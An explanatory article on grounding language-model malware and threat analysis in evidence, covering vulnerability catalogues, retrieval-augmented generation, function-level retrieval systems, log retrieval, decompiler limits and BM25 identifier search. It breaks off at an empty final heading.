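# Retrieval-grounded language models for malware and threat analysis

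## What does it mean to ground a language model's malware analysis in evidence?

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal passwords, encrypt files for ransom or give an outsider control of a computer. Malware analysts take these programs apart to learn what they do and how to stop them. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text, can help because they handle code as well as prose and write fluent reports. But they also produce unsupported statements, such as an internet address that appears nowhere in the file or a catalogue number that belongs to something else. Retrieval-grounded systems are designed to prevent this. They collect evidence, give it to the model with the question, and prompt the model to base its answer on that evidence. An answer is grounded, as the term is used here, when a reader can trace each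 statement in it to a piece of evidence.

### What a malware analyst produces

A malware analyst examines a suspicious file, called the sample, and writes a report. The report describes the program's behaviour and, where possible, names its family, a line of related programs such as the ransomware Magniber. It lists indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are traces that defenders can search for on other machines, such as an internet address, a registry key, or a file hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents). It maps the behaviour to numbered techniques in a public catalogue, so that other teams know which method the analyst means. It also advises defenders on what to block or repair. In *LCC-LLM*, Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) built a system for Windows malware that does most of this. They object that older classifiers give a family label without the code or indicators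 an analyst would need to check it.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Microsoft employees, describes how the company's threat researchers work. They decide which published articles deserve attention, search for more material on each incident, and then draft a report. A single incident typically takes them several hours. Meanwhile, large analysis platforms process roughly 1.2 million previously unseen files a day, which *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites as the reason for automating the initial review.

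Analysts get facts about a sample through static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis means examining a file's headers, imported operating-system functions, text strings and code without running it. Tools can translate the code back into a readable form. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs which processes start, which files change and which addresses the program contacts. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a test of language models on such logs, includes a shortened example in which a file named invoice_scanner.exe starts the Windows tool rundll32.exe, which then starts svchost.exe. Malware authors can evade both methods. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues explain that they compress or encrypt the real code until launch, which leaves static tools little to read, and make programs delay or look for signs of a sandbox before doing anything malicious.

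### The four catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the catalogues that supply the numbers used in these reports. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. Each CVE number refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the program's *Terminology*. Two numbers that differ by a single digit therefore refer to different vulnerabilities, possibly in unrelated products, so a nearly correct CVE number is of no use.

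A CVE record starts with just the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected software. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected versions, but only for vulnerabilities it prioritizes, such as those that attackers are known to exploit. NIST, which runs the database, also notes in *CVEs and the NVD Process* that records change after publication. Staff revise descriptions, vendors dispute entries, and one CVE number may become several.

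The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake. The University of Bamberg's *Weaknesses* distinguishes a CVE, which is a flaw in a real product, from a CWE, the kind of mistake that caused it. For example, writing past the end of a block of memory is CWE-787, and reading past the end is CWE-125. Version 5.0, from October 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

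The other two catalogues describe what attackers do. MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9* contains 559 attack patterns, which are ways of exploiting weaknesses in applications, such as entering database commands into a web form. ATT&CK covers what an intruder does across a whole operation, including staying on a machine, moving to the next one and taking data out. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* therefore recommends CAPEC for people who build and test applications and ATT&CK for people who defend networks. ATT&CK groups its techniques under tactics, which are the goals they serve. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version for company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques in October 2026.

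These catalogues link to one another. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models with retrieval, uses the official links from vulnerability to weakness, weakness to attack pattern, and attack pattern to technique. But much of what analysts know is outside the catalogues, in prose reports that security vendors publish. A vendor may write that an intruder "harvested credentials from memory", while ATT&CK lists the technique as T1003.001, LSASS Memory.

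### When is a claim unsupported?

A claim is unsupported when neither the sample nor the retrieved material backs it, though it may still be true. In *Cybersecurity with LLMs and RAGs*, Simoni and Saracino asked two small models, both now several generations old, for the CVE number of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows vulnerability. Mistral 7b correctly gave CVE-2017-0144, while Gemma 2b incorrectly gave CVE-2017-0152. Both answers were unsupported because neither model had retrieved anything. A supported claim can also be false if the retrieved report it matches is wrong.

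An unsupported claim is a problem for an analyst even when it is true, because it looks the same as a false one. Simoni and Saracino printed the probabilities behind each piece of the two answers, and the last three digits of Gemma's answer had probabilities of about 40%, 28% and 20%. The finished number shows none of that uncertainty, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to look it up, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

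Wrong catalogue numbers and descriptions are the easiest of these errors to check. In the same paper, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral all misdescribed CVE-2019-15949, a flaw in the monitoring software Nagios XI. GPT-4 attributed it to a database administration tool and GPT-3.5 to a web server. GPT-4 answered half of 50 CVE questions correctly. When it could search the web first, it described CVE-2019-15949 correctly. These scores come from GPT-4-era models, so they are weak evidence of how many CVE numbers a current model remembers, but no model of any size can remember a vulnerability published after its training.

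Invented indicators do more direct damage because defenders feed indicators into blocking and search tools. Kim and colleagues gave models 634 malicious scripts and asked for the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file locations in them. When the indicators were hard to recover, smaller models often returned the examples from the instructions. The strongest models more often tried to rebuild a value that was in the script and got it wrong. Both outputs are useless as indicators, but an analyst can correct a wrongly rebuilt value by tracing it to a line of code, whereas a copied example has no source in the script.

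Some fabricated details are easy to detect automatically. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of rules that models write for network intrusion detectors, counts a rule as hallucinated if it contains an IP address absent from the supplied material, or cites a CVE or exploit that the material neither includes nor logically implies. By this measure, 2.81% of rules were hallucinated when the prompt had no exploit examples, and 12.91% when it did. The test detects only easy cases, since a rule that cites the right CVE but misdescribes the attack would pass.

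Family and actor names are harder to check because there is usually some weak evidence for them. Suppose a model finds that a program injects code into other processes and concludes that it is Agent Tesla, a known password stealer. Agent Tesla does inject code, but MITRE's *Process Injection* (2017), the ATT&CK page for the technique, lists more than eighty other entries that do too, so the behaviour alone cannot identify the program. Stronger evidence can also be inconclusive. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues used a fingerprint of a program's imported functions to suggest families for samples they could not otherwise label, but warned that shared imports do not prove shared behaviour. Sometimes a name has no supporting evidence at all. For example, Mixtral's answer about CVE-2019-15949 linked the flaw to Imminent Monitor, an unrelated remote-control tool.

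The remaining kind is a behaviour that the code does not show. For example, a model might report password theft because a Python package imports a networking library and contains the word "password" in an error message, even though no line of code sends a password anywhere. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) attributes hallucinated indicators to scanning for keywords instead of analysing the code. Such a claim is hard to refute because the analyst has to read enough of the program to be confident that the behaviour is missing.

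### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The standard method for supplying evidence is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it under that name for general questions, with Wikipedia as the collection. Their procedure still gives the outline:

1. Split the documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each.
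2. Index the chunks so that a search is fast. Their index held a vector for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its meaning; an index of words is the other common choice.
3. Turn the question into a query of the same form and score the chunks against it.
4. Keep the k chunks with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 during training.
5. Build the prompt by joining the question to the retrieved text.
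6. Have the language model generate an answer from that prompt.

The 2020 system handled the last two steps in a way that is worth spelling out. It paired the question with one chunk at a time, computed how probable an answer was given each pairing, and added up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a chunk, and the sum runs over the top k chunks. The term p(z | x) is the search component's estimate of the probability that a chunk is relevant, so chunks with lower estimates count for less. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues describe the now more familiar form, p(y | x, Z), in which the model receives the whole set of retrieved chunks, Z, together. This form is simpler and lets the model combine facts from several chunks, but it has no relevance weights, so the model itself has to separate the relevant chunks in the prompt from the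 irrelevant ones.

Each step can lose evidence. A CVE record is short enough to keep as one chunk, but a vendor report may run to many pages, and splitting it carelessly can separate an internet address from the sentence identifying the malware that uses it. If the right chunk ranks sixth and k is 5, the model never receives it.

Retrieval improved factual accuracy in the original experiments. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one written with retrieval and one by a similar model without it. They found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the other in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer, without retraining. This may be the larger benefit for threat analysis. Dror Poleg, who tracks monthly totals from the US vulnerability database, counted 9,919 new CVE records in July 2026, up from 3,933 a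 year earlier. Catalogue labels also change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. A model trained on the old labels will keep using them unless someone gives it the new ones.

Yet a model can answer without using the text it is given. On one set of questions, the 2020 system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved chunk contained the correct answer. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers out of documents, and it is an advantage when answering quiz questions. In a malware report, however, the analyst may have to verify such an answer by hand. The fact-checking dataset FEVER, on which they also tested their system, has labels better suited to malware reports: the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide.

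### External knowledge and sample evidence

Lewis and colleagues needed only one collection to retrieve from, but malware analysis needs two kinds of evidence. External knowledge is material about threats in general, such as catalogues, vendor reports and descriptions of known malware families. It can establish which product a CVE number concerns, how ATT&CK defines a technique, or which addresses a family used last year. Sample evidence is what tools extract from the file under study. It can establish which functions the program imports, which address its code contains, or which process it started in the sandbox.

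Retrieved reports and evidence from the sample cannot replace each other. Suppose a retrieved report describes a malware family that contacts a certain server, and the model writes that the sample contacts that server. The claim has a source, and an automatic check that searches the retrieved text for the address will pass it. But the report is about other files, so the claim is still unsupported without evidence from the sample itself.

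Many of the most useful answers require both the sample and reference material. To assign a technique number, the model needs the code that shows the behaviour and the catalogue entry that defines it. To name a family, it needs features of the sample and a family description that matches them closely enough to rule out other families. Advice often depends on a fact that neither source contains, such as whether the organisation runs the vulnerable version.

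### An invented example

This example is invented, including the product, the CVE numbers and the vendor report. An analyst has a Windows program that contains the text string "CVE-2031-40817". The program opens another running program, reserves memory there, writes code into that memory and starts that code. The analyst asks two questions: "What is CVE-2031-40817?" and "What technique is it when a program writes code into another running program and starts it there?" The collection has four records.

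| Record | What it is | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | The right CVE record | CVE-2031-40817: HarborMail Server before 4.2 lets remote attackers run commands through the login form. |
| B | A CVE record for the same product, one digit different | CVE-2031-40877: HarborMail Server before 4.2 lets remote attackers read files through the attachment viewer. |
| C | The ATT&CK entry | T1055, Process Injection: "executing arbitrary code in the address space of a separate live process". |
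| D | A vendor report | The loader copies its payload into the memory of the user's open browser, and the browser then runs it. |

The text of record C comes from MITRE's definition; the other records are made up. Record A answers the CVE question. Record B is a distractor that shares almost every word with A but describes a different flaw. Records C and D are both relevant to the behaviour question. C gives the technique's name and number, while D describes a concrete case of the same behaviour without giving either.

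Even with record A, the model can claim more than the evidence supports. Record A supports the claim that CVE-2031-40817 is a flaw in HarborMail's login form, and the string shows that the file contains that number. Nothing so far shows that the program exploits the flaw. The string might be left over from a scanner that only looks for vulnerable servers. To show exploitation, the analyst would need code that sends the attack or a sandbox log that records it.

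### How to measure the search and the answer

Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the system returned. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either one is low. Recall at k is recall when only the top k results count. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is its average over all questions.

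Suppose a search system ranks the four records B, A, D, C for the CVE question and D, B, C, A for the behaviour question. The top three results for the behaviour question include both relevant records and one irrelevant one, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2 = 1, and F1 is 0.8. With k = 1, recall is 0 for the CVE question, because the irrelevant record B came first, and 1/2 for the behaviour question. The average is 0.25, which rises to 0.75 with k = 2 and 1 with k = 3. The reciprocal ranks are 1/2 and 1, so MRR is 0.75.

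The behaviour question gets a perfect reciprocal rank here because record D came first, but this is misleading, since the technique number is in record C, which came third. A system that passes only the top two records to the model gives it a good description of the behaviour but no technique number, so if the model writes "T1055", the number comes from its training. MRR suits questions with one right record, such as a CVE lookup, while recall at k is more informative when an answer needs several.

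Precision, recall and F1 apply to the model's output in the same way, with indicators or technique numbers in place of records. The best model that Kim and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 65.4 out of 100 on indicators. A small model in their study had a precision of 31% before they gave it tools and extra training, so about seven in ten of the indicators it returned were wrong. Low precision and low recall often occur together. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* classes 73.9% of imperfect answers about Python packages as "mixed", meaning that the model both missed real indicators and added false ones, and rates these answers as the most work for an analyst to repair. *CyberSOCEval* scores more strictly, giving a model credit for a question only if it selects every correct option and no incorrect one. An answer with four correct indicators and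 one invented one would earn no credit.

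## What evidence comes from the sample itself?

Tools can extract many kinds of evidence from a suspicious file, and each kind supports only some claims. The table lists the main kinds for a Windows program.

| Evidence | What it is | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | The block at the start of a file that describes its layout to the operating system | File type, target processor, stated build time | Behaviour; authors can also forge the build time |
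| Imports | The operating-system functions that the file lists as needed | The program has access to an action | Whether any code performs it, and on what |
| Strings | Readable text inside the file | The file contains this address or path | Whether the program uses it |
| Disassembly | The processor's instructions as text | The exact operations in the code | Their purpose |
| Decompiled code | A C-like reconstruction of those instructions | What a function does with its data | Original names and types, which the tool has to guess |
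| Call graph | A map of which functions call which | A route from the program's start to a function | Calls whose target the program works out while running |
| Capability matches | Hits from rules that describe a behaviour as a combination of imports, strings and instructions | The file contains that combination | Whether the combination has an innocent use here |
| Sandbox events | A log of one run on an isolated machine | The action happened in that run | What the program does on other machines |

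The invented program that writes code into another running program might import OpenProcess, VirtualAllocEx, WriteProcessMemory and CreateRemoteThread, the Windows functions for opening another program, reserving memory in it, writing there and starting a thread there. These imports make injection possible, but a debugger may import the same four functions for legitimate reasons, and an included library may import them for a feature the program never uses. Decompiled code is better evidence if it contains the four calls in order, all acting on the same target. A sandbox log that records the write and the new thread establishes that injection happened, though only in that run. A missing import proves little, because a program can also look up functions by name while running.

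Strings need the same care, partly because tools recover them in different ways. *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOSS, a free tool that finds text stored plainly in the file, text that the program assembles piece by piece in memory, and text that a decoding routine produces. An address recovered in any of these ways supports the claim that the file contains it. To claim that the program contacts the address, an analyst needs code that passes it to a networking function or a sandbox event showing the connection.

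### Why the whole program does not go into the prompt

Most programs, once decompiled, contain too much code to give to the model in full. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, compiled 18 leaked malware projects and counted the functions before and after. Alina, which steals payment-card data from shop tills, went from 121 functions in the source code to 4,474 in the compiled file, because the compiler adds helper functions and copies in library code. The compiled files also lacked the original function names, so a decompiler labels each function by its address, for example sub_4016A0. Comparing every function in Alina with each of the 203 ATT&CK techniques in the study would take more than 900,000 judgements.

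Android apps can be larger still. *TraceRAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) split one malicious app into 86,035 pieces of code. Longer prompts would not entirely solve the problem, since Xuan and colleagues point out that answers get worse over very long inputs, even in models that accept them. They add that safety training may make a model refuse when given a complete piece of malware.

Systems usually get around this with function-level retrieval. They treat the sample as the collection and each function as a chunk, then search for the few functions relevant to a question. This is difficult because the analyst's question is in English and the chunks are in code, often with meaningless names.

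### TraceRAG: searching summaries of the code

TraceRAG, which Zhang and colleagues built for Android apps, deals with this by searching descriptions of the code instead of the code. It works in seven steps, and OpenAI's o3-mini model does all the reading and writing:

1. A decompiler turns the app back into Java.
2. A parser cuts the Java into methods, Java's name for functions, and keeps the surrounding declarations with each one.
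3. The model deletes code that can never run.
4. The model summarises each method, including anything suspicious. The system stores the summary's vector with the code, the method name and the class name (a class is a group of related methods).
5. Eleven fixed questions go to this index, such as whether the app sends messages that cost money without consent. Each question retrieves the five methods with the closest summaries, and the model discards irrelevant ones.
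6. The model examines each remaining method. If the method calls another whose code it needs, it requests that method by name and class, and the system fetches it.
7. The model combines the results into a report with the code locations behind each finding.

Step 6 lets the system trace a call chain, the sequence of methods that carries out a behaviour. The report on one app described a method that read a web address from a variable, downloaded an image without notifying the user and saved it in the phone's camera folder. An analyst can check each link in such a chain against the code.

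Zhang and colleagues tested TraceRAG on 100 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive, with 70 labeled malicious and 30 labeled benign. TraceRAG flagged all 70 malicious apps and 10 of the benign ones, so its accuracy was 90%. The team then rechecked the 30 benign labels with newer antivirus scans and by reading code. Seven of the ten false alarms turned out to be malicious, as did one app that TraceRAG had passed. The corrected labels raised its accuracy to 96%. The correction seems reasonable, since one label dated from a 2014 scan, but the team did not recheck the 70 malicious labels in the same way. After the correction, 78 of the 100 apps were malicious, so a program that flagged every app would have been 78% accurate.

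The other headline result, 83.81% for identifying behaviour, covers only three broad categories: information theft, financial abuse and abuse of system privileges. For each of the 70 malicious apps, the team checked whether TraceRAG correctly marked each category as present or absent, and it was right in 176 of 210 cases. Financial abuse was the weakest category, at 75.71%. Java code does not reliably show whether a user agreed to a text message or how a screen looks, so it can be hard to tell from the code whether the message is fraud or a button is misleading. The score does not measure whether the individual statements in a report are supported.

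Specialists from Google's Android security team were less positive after reviewing reports on 24 apps that AndroZoo lists as malware. Asked whether the final verdict was accurate, they answered yes in 53% of 30 responses, no in 17% and unsure in 30%. On behaviour, they agreed with the report in about two thirds of responses. The sample is small, but these specialists are well placed to notice when the code does not support a plausible explanation.

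The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, though only on a single app. With raw code in the index instead of summaries, none of the top five results was relevant. Without splitting and cleaning, TraceRAG found two of the app's seven malicious behaviours instead of all seven. Without follow-up requests, it described what code might be for but could not explain how the behaviour worked. The summaries are expensive, though. The 100 reports cost about $600.

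### Matching functions to ATT&CK techniques

TTPDetect, an agent from Xuan and colleagues, reverses the direction of the search by starting from the definition of an ATT&CK technique and looking for functions in the sample that might carry it out.

First, the model gives every decompiled function a descriptive name and a short summary. It starts with functions that call no others, so when it reaches a function higher up, it already has summaries of everything that function calls. The system then turns each technique definition and each renamed function into a vector and keeps the functions closest to each technique (dense retrieval). A language model reads each of these candidate functions and lists every technique that might plausibly apply, with a confidence score for each. The system drops any function-technique pair that is not on the list or scores too low.

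The paper's main example shows why the filter is necessary. The query was the definition of T1041, Exfiltration Over C2 Channel, which means sending stolen data over the connection the attacker uses to control the malware. The top results included a function called udp_flood_attack, which floods a target with network traffic in a denial-of-service attack. Both send data over a network, and the vectors reflected that similarity more than the difference in purpose. Flooding a target does not steal data, so the language model did not list T1041 for the function and the system dropped the pair. Across eight real malware files, the complete search left 85.89% fewer pairs to examine than dense retrieval alone.

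The agent then examines each surviving pair more closely. A single function often gives too little evidence, so the agent can fetch the functions that call the candidate and those it calls. For example, one function in the study collected browser cookies and saved them to a file. On its own, it did not look like T1074, Data Staged, because nothing in it suggested that the malware would later send the file anywhere. The agent also receives a checklist for each technique, which the model prepared in advance from MITRE's descriptions. The checklist gives signs for and against the technique and ways to tell it from similar ones.

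In a test on 14 techniques and 181 functions, the agent reached 93.25% precision and 93.81% recall. A simple prompt with the same descriptive names and summaries reached 82.87% precision and 75.03% recall. The agent's recall fell to 74.30% when it could not fetch related functions, and its precision fell to 77.83% without the checklists. Even the full agent missed a third of the true T1041 cases.

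This test covered every combination of function and technique, so it measures the agent's judgement more than its search. On the eight real malware files, which test both, the agent reported 95 techniques, and human reviewers confirmed 83 of them (87.37%). The number it missed is mostly unknown, because only two files came with an expert report on that exact sample. Those reports listed seven techniques, and the agent found six.

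Descriptive function names can also mislead a model. The model named one function unhookModuleExports because it removes the hooks that security software places in system libraries to monitor programs. The correct technique is T1562, Impair Defenses. When Xuan and colleagues asked a model to list the function's techniques freely, it listed T1562 and four wrong ones, including T1070, Indicator Removal, which covers deleting traces such as logs. When given the definition of T1070 and asked directly whether it applied, the model still answered yes and cited the function's name. Because a model had inferred that name, it is useful for search but is not evidence from the sample. An analyst who wants to verify a technique should check the function's instructions.

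### Retrieval over incident logs

Sandbox logs raise a similar problem of size, as do logs from real networks where malware has run. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) studied network logs in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*. Their evidence comes from the traffic and logins around an infected machine, so it can show what the malware contacted but not what else its code could do.

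Their system first runs a library of fixed queries on the raw logs, for instance for severe alerts, file downloads or login records, and condenses the matches into ranked counts. Each condensed result becomes one chunk. For each question, dense retrieval searches these chunks, not the raw logs, and selects the seven closest. The system then prompts the model to answer with specific evidence or state that it found none, and to list the chunks it relied on.

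In one case with 3,694 log events, alerts showed that the machine at 10.1.17.215 was behaving maliciously but did not identify its user. Login records connected that address to the account shutchenson. Download records showed the same address fetching a script from an outside server. The model had to use the shared address to join the alerts, login records and download records.

Cadet and colleagues tested eight models on 17 malware scenarios from public training exercises, with 129 questions and expert solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average recall of 94% and DeepSeek V3 89%. Both are well behind current models. The team then varied the number of chunks:

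| Chunks retrieved | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| 7 | 94% | 89% | 81% | 68% |
| 14 | 94% | 89% | 78% | 64% |

With one chunk, Claude scored below GPT-5.2, partly because it tended to answer that the information was missing, while the GPT models answered from whatever they had. This lowered Claude's recall, although an analyst would often prefer to be told that the information is missing. With more chunks, Claude and DeepSeek gained much more, because they combined facts from several sources. Going from 7 to 14 chunks helped almost none of the eight models.

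Recall also doesn't penalize wrong additions. On questions with several correct answers, 107 of the 141 indicators that Claude gave were in the expert solutions (about 76%), compared with 65 of 221 for GPT-5.2 (about 29%). Some of the extra indicators were suspicious and may have been correct, since the solutions were not exhaustive. Others were plainly wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 listed addresses belonging to Microsoft along with the correct server when it was asked which servers controlled a password stealer called Koi. The logs showed that the infected machine had contacted those addresses, and GPT-5.2 wrongly treated this as evidence that they controlled the malware.

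The comparison without retrieval shows that some selection of log entries is necessary, but not that dense retrieval has to do it. The team tried it on only one scenario, where Claude's recall fell from 100% to 50%. The system had filled the prompt with the earliest 158 of the 3,694 log entries, and the attack appeared later. The fixed queries may account for much of the system's performance, and the team developed them on the kinds of attack it then tested. For one scenario, the team had to rewrite a filter that normally discards traffic to a Google service, because the attacker had hosted the malware's installer there. The system would not have that kind of adjustment for an unfamiliar attack, so 94% is probably optimistic for new incidents.

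### When the evidence is missing

In the log study, one query returned only the ten most frequent values in each field and so omitted the eleventh control server in one scenario. No model could have reported that server from the logs it received, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the list was incomplete.

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's real code until launch, so static tools find a short unpacking routine, few imports and many meaningless strings. Chen, Wu and colleagues judged 68.8% of the strings they extracted to be unreadable, even after filtering. Their system identifies a malware family by comparing a sample's strings with strings that occur in only one known family. Using a formula to score the matches, it ranked the correct family first for 40% of test samples. A fine-tuned language model given the retrieved matches was 37% accurate, and 55% of its errors involved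 unreadable strings.

Running the program can recover some of what packing hides. When Chen, Wu and colleagues added strings from a sandbox for five difficult families, average accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Accuracy on the ransomware family Stop rose from 20% to 100%, while accuracy on DarkGate stayed at zero. Each family had at most five test samples, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a sandbox can help a lot with some malware and not at all with other malware.

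A sandbox log misses code that is in the file but does not run. The function that removes security hooks runs only under certain conditions, such as inside a browser protected by security software, so a log from a machine without that browser would not show it. TraceRAG instead reads Java code, so it misses behaviour in native libraries, which are parts of an app compiled to machine code, and in code that the app loads after it starts.

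How the model handles missing evidence depends partly on the system around it. If none of the five methods TraceRAG retrieves for a question is relevant, it drops the question and states in the final report that it found no malicious activity of that kind. This may only mean that the search failed or that the behaviour was in a library that nobody decompiled, but a reader may take it as a finding about the app. A safer report would state which parts of the file the tools could read.

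The choice of decompiler can also hide behaviour. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, compiled 50 malicious and 50 benign programs, decompiled each with two free tools, Ghidra and RetDec, and asked models whether the code was malicious. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 71.8 with Ghidra's output, 61.1 with RetDec's and 79.5 with both. Most errors were missed malware, which suggests that one tool obscured behaviour that the other revealed. Using both raised the score for four of the five main models, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.3 with RetDec alone and 85.4 with both. The test also left out packed files, for which both tools would have revealed little.

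### When the code is misleading

Malware authors add dead code, which never runs, to confuse analysts and their tools. Zhang and colleagues show a method from a malicious blood-sugar app that checks whether the current week of the month is at least 656. No month has that many weeks, so the code inside the check never runs. The model removed dozens of such lines, leaving a short loop that picks characters out of a scrambled string. If dead code stays in, a model may describe it as behaviour, and the summary will match the wrong searches. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the model occasionally deletes code that does run, so later steps work from a cleaned method with part of its behaviour missing.

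Other tools try to undo obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found that tools with fixed rules handled variations in real malware poorly. General reasoning models made the code easier to read, but a model trained for the task was better at recovering what the code did, so readability is a poor sign of accuracy.

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) compares how often decompiled code compiles with how often it behaves like the original. Ordinary decompilers mark what they cannot resolve with placeholders, such as the type name undefined4, and their output often fails to compile. Decompilers based on language models produce clean code that compiles more often. The team tested whether behavior was preserved by running the original and decompiled functions on many generated inputs and comparing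 the results. On functions from public software libraries, the strongest model for rewriting Ghidra's output raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74% to 62%.

In one case, a language-model decompiler made an error in a small function that converts a grid position into coordinates. It merged two variables that usually hold the same value. Its version passed all ten tests that came with the function, but matched the original on only 70 of 100 new inputs. Ghidra's less readable version matched on all 100. In other cases, the models invented data fields, types or calls to functions that were not in the program.

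These were ordinary functions and known vulnerabilities, not malware, so the error rates may not carry over, but the problem for grounding still applies. Unlike a placeholder, an invented function call gives the analyst and the model no sign that something is unknown, and a model that cites it will appear to have evidence from the sample.

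## How are exact identifiers found?

Once tools have extracted a file hash, function name or CVE number from a sample, a system can search external knowledge for it. The match has to be exact, since CVE-2031-40817 and CVE-2031-40877 are different flaws. Systems can search by keyword, look up a record directly by its number, or use pattern matching to find any text that has the form of an identifier.

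### The inverted index

Keyword search relies on an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book. The textbook page *A first take at building an inverted index* gives the first steps: collect the documents, cut each one into terms, and normalise the terms, for instance by turning "Friends" into "friend". The program then stores a list of the documents that contain each term. For the four invented records, part of the index would look like this:

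| Term | Records |
|---|---|
| cve-2031-40817 | A |
| cve-2031-40877 | B |
| harbormail | A, B |
| memory | D |
| the | A, B, C, D |

The search engine reads only the lists for a query's terms, so it stays fast even with hundreds of thousands of records.

### How BM25 ranks the records

BM25 is the usual formula for ranking the records on those lists. It adds up a score for each query term q:

score = Σ IDF(q) · f / (f + k1 · (1 − b + b · L / Lavg))

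IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

This is the version used in Lucene, a free search library, as described in *BM25S* (Lù, 2024). IDF is the rarity weight, which is higher for terms found in fewer records. N is the number of records in the collection, and n is the number that contain the term. *HackerSignal* (Ampel and Samtani, 2026) presents a search test built on 340,536 descriptions from the US vulnerability database. In a collection of that size, a term found in one record has a weight of about 12.3, while one found in 34,000 records has a weight of about 2.3.

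The rest of the formula measures how prominent the term is within one record. In it, f is the number of times the term occurs in the record, and k1 controls how quickly repeats stop adding to the score. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity* gives a default k1 of 1.2. At that value, a term in a record of average length receives 45% of its rarity weight for one occurrence, 63% for two and 89% for ten.

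L is the record's length and Lavg is the average length. Long records are more likely to mention a term by chance, so the formula lowers their scores. The setting b controls the strength of this adjustment, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), with a default of 0.75. A single mention in a record ten times the average length gets only 10% of the rarity weight.

An identifier therefore usually decides the ranking. In a record of average length, one mention of a unique CVE number adds 5.6 to the score, while a word found in a tenth of the collection adds about 1.0. A record without the number would have to match at least six such words to rank higher. But one mention in a vendor report ten times as long adds only 1.2, so a short record that matches two common words would rank above the report. The formula also doesn't measure importance, so a typing error that occurs in only one record gets the same weight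 as a unique CVE number, 12.3.

For the query "What is CVE-2031-40817?", only record A contains the number, and no record contains "what" or "is". With N = 4 and n = 1, the rarity weight is 1.20, and record A scores 0.57. Record B scores zero because it shares no words with the query.

Identifiers can matter less than these results indicate. Ampel and Samtani used advisories, exploit descriptions and similar texts as queries and measured how well several search methods found the matching CVE record. About a quarter of the queries contained the right CVE number, yet removing CVE numbers changed the mean reciprocal rank by at most 0.004 for any method. A likely reason is that 46.1% of the queries shared at least 100 consecutive characters with the right description, so the ordinary words were enough to find the record. A short question like the one above has no such shared text to match.

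### Direct lookup and pattern matching

A direct lookup returns the record stored under exactly the identifier given, or reports that there is none, without any scoring. It is the best tool for a question about one CVE number, partly because "not found" is a useful answer, although that answer doesn't prove the number is invented. *Never Emitted* (2026), a study of vulnerability records, took 309 CVE numbers from published GitHub security advisories and looked them up in the CVE Program's own record service, which returned "not found" for six of them.

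Pattern matching is the right tool when a program does not know in advance which identifiers a text contains. It uses a regular expression, which describes the form a string can take, to pull CVE numbers out of a question or internet addresses out of a vendor report, and the program can then look each one up. A match shows only that the text contains something with the right form. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) searched proposed code changes for vulnerability numbers and got many false positives from a collection of vulnerability-detection templates. One proposed change to that collection updated 3,147 templates and named 120 different CVE numbers in its description.

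BM25 is more useful when a question mixes an identifier with ordinary words, or when the analyst wants every report that mentions a vulnerability and not just its official record. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues use it to find hashes and function names as well as catalogue numbers. The methods can also be combined. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Borah, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), adding a CVE pattern to a system that already used BM25 raised its accuracy on one set of questions by about ten percentage points.

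### When the search engine splits an identifier

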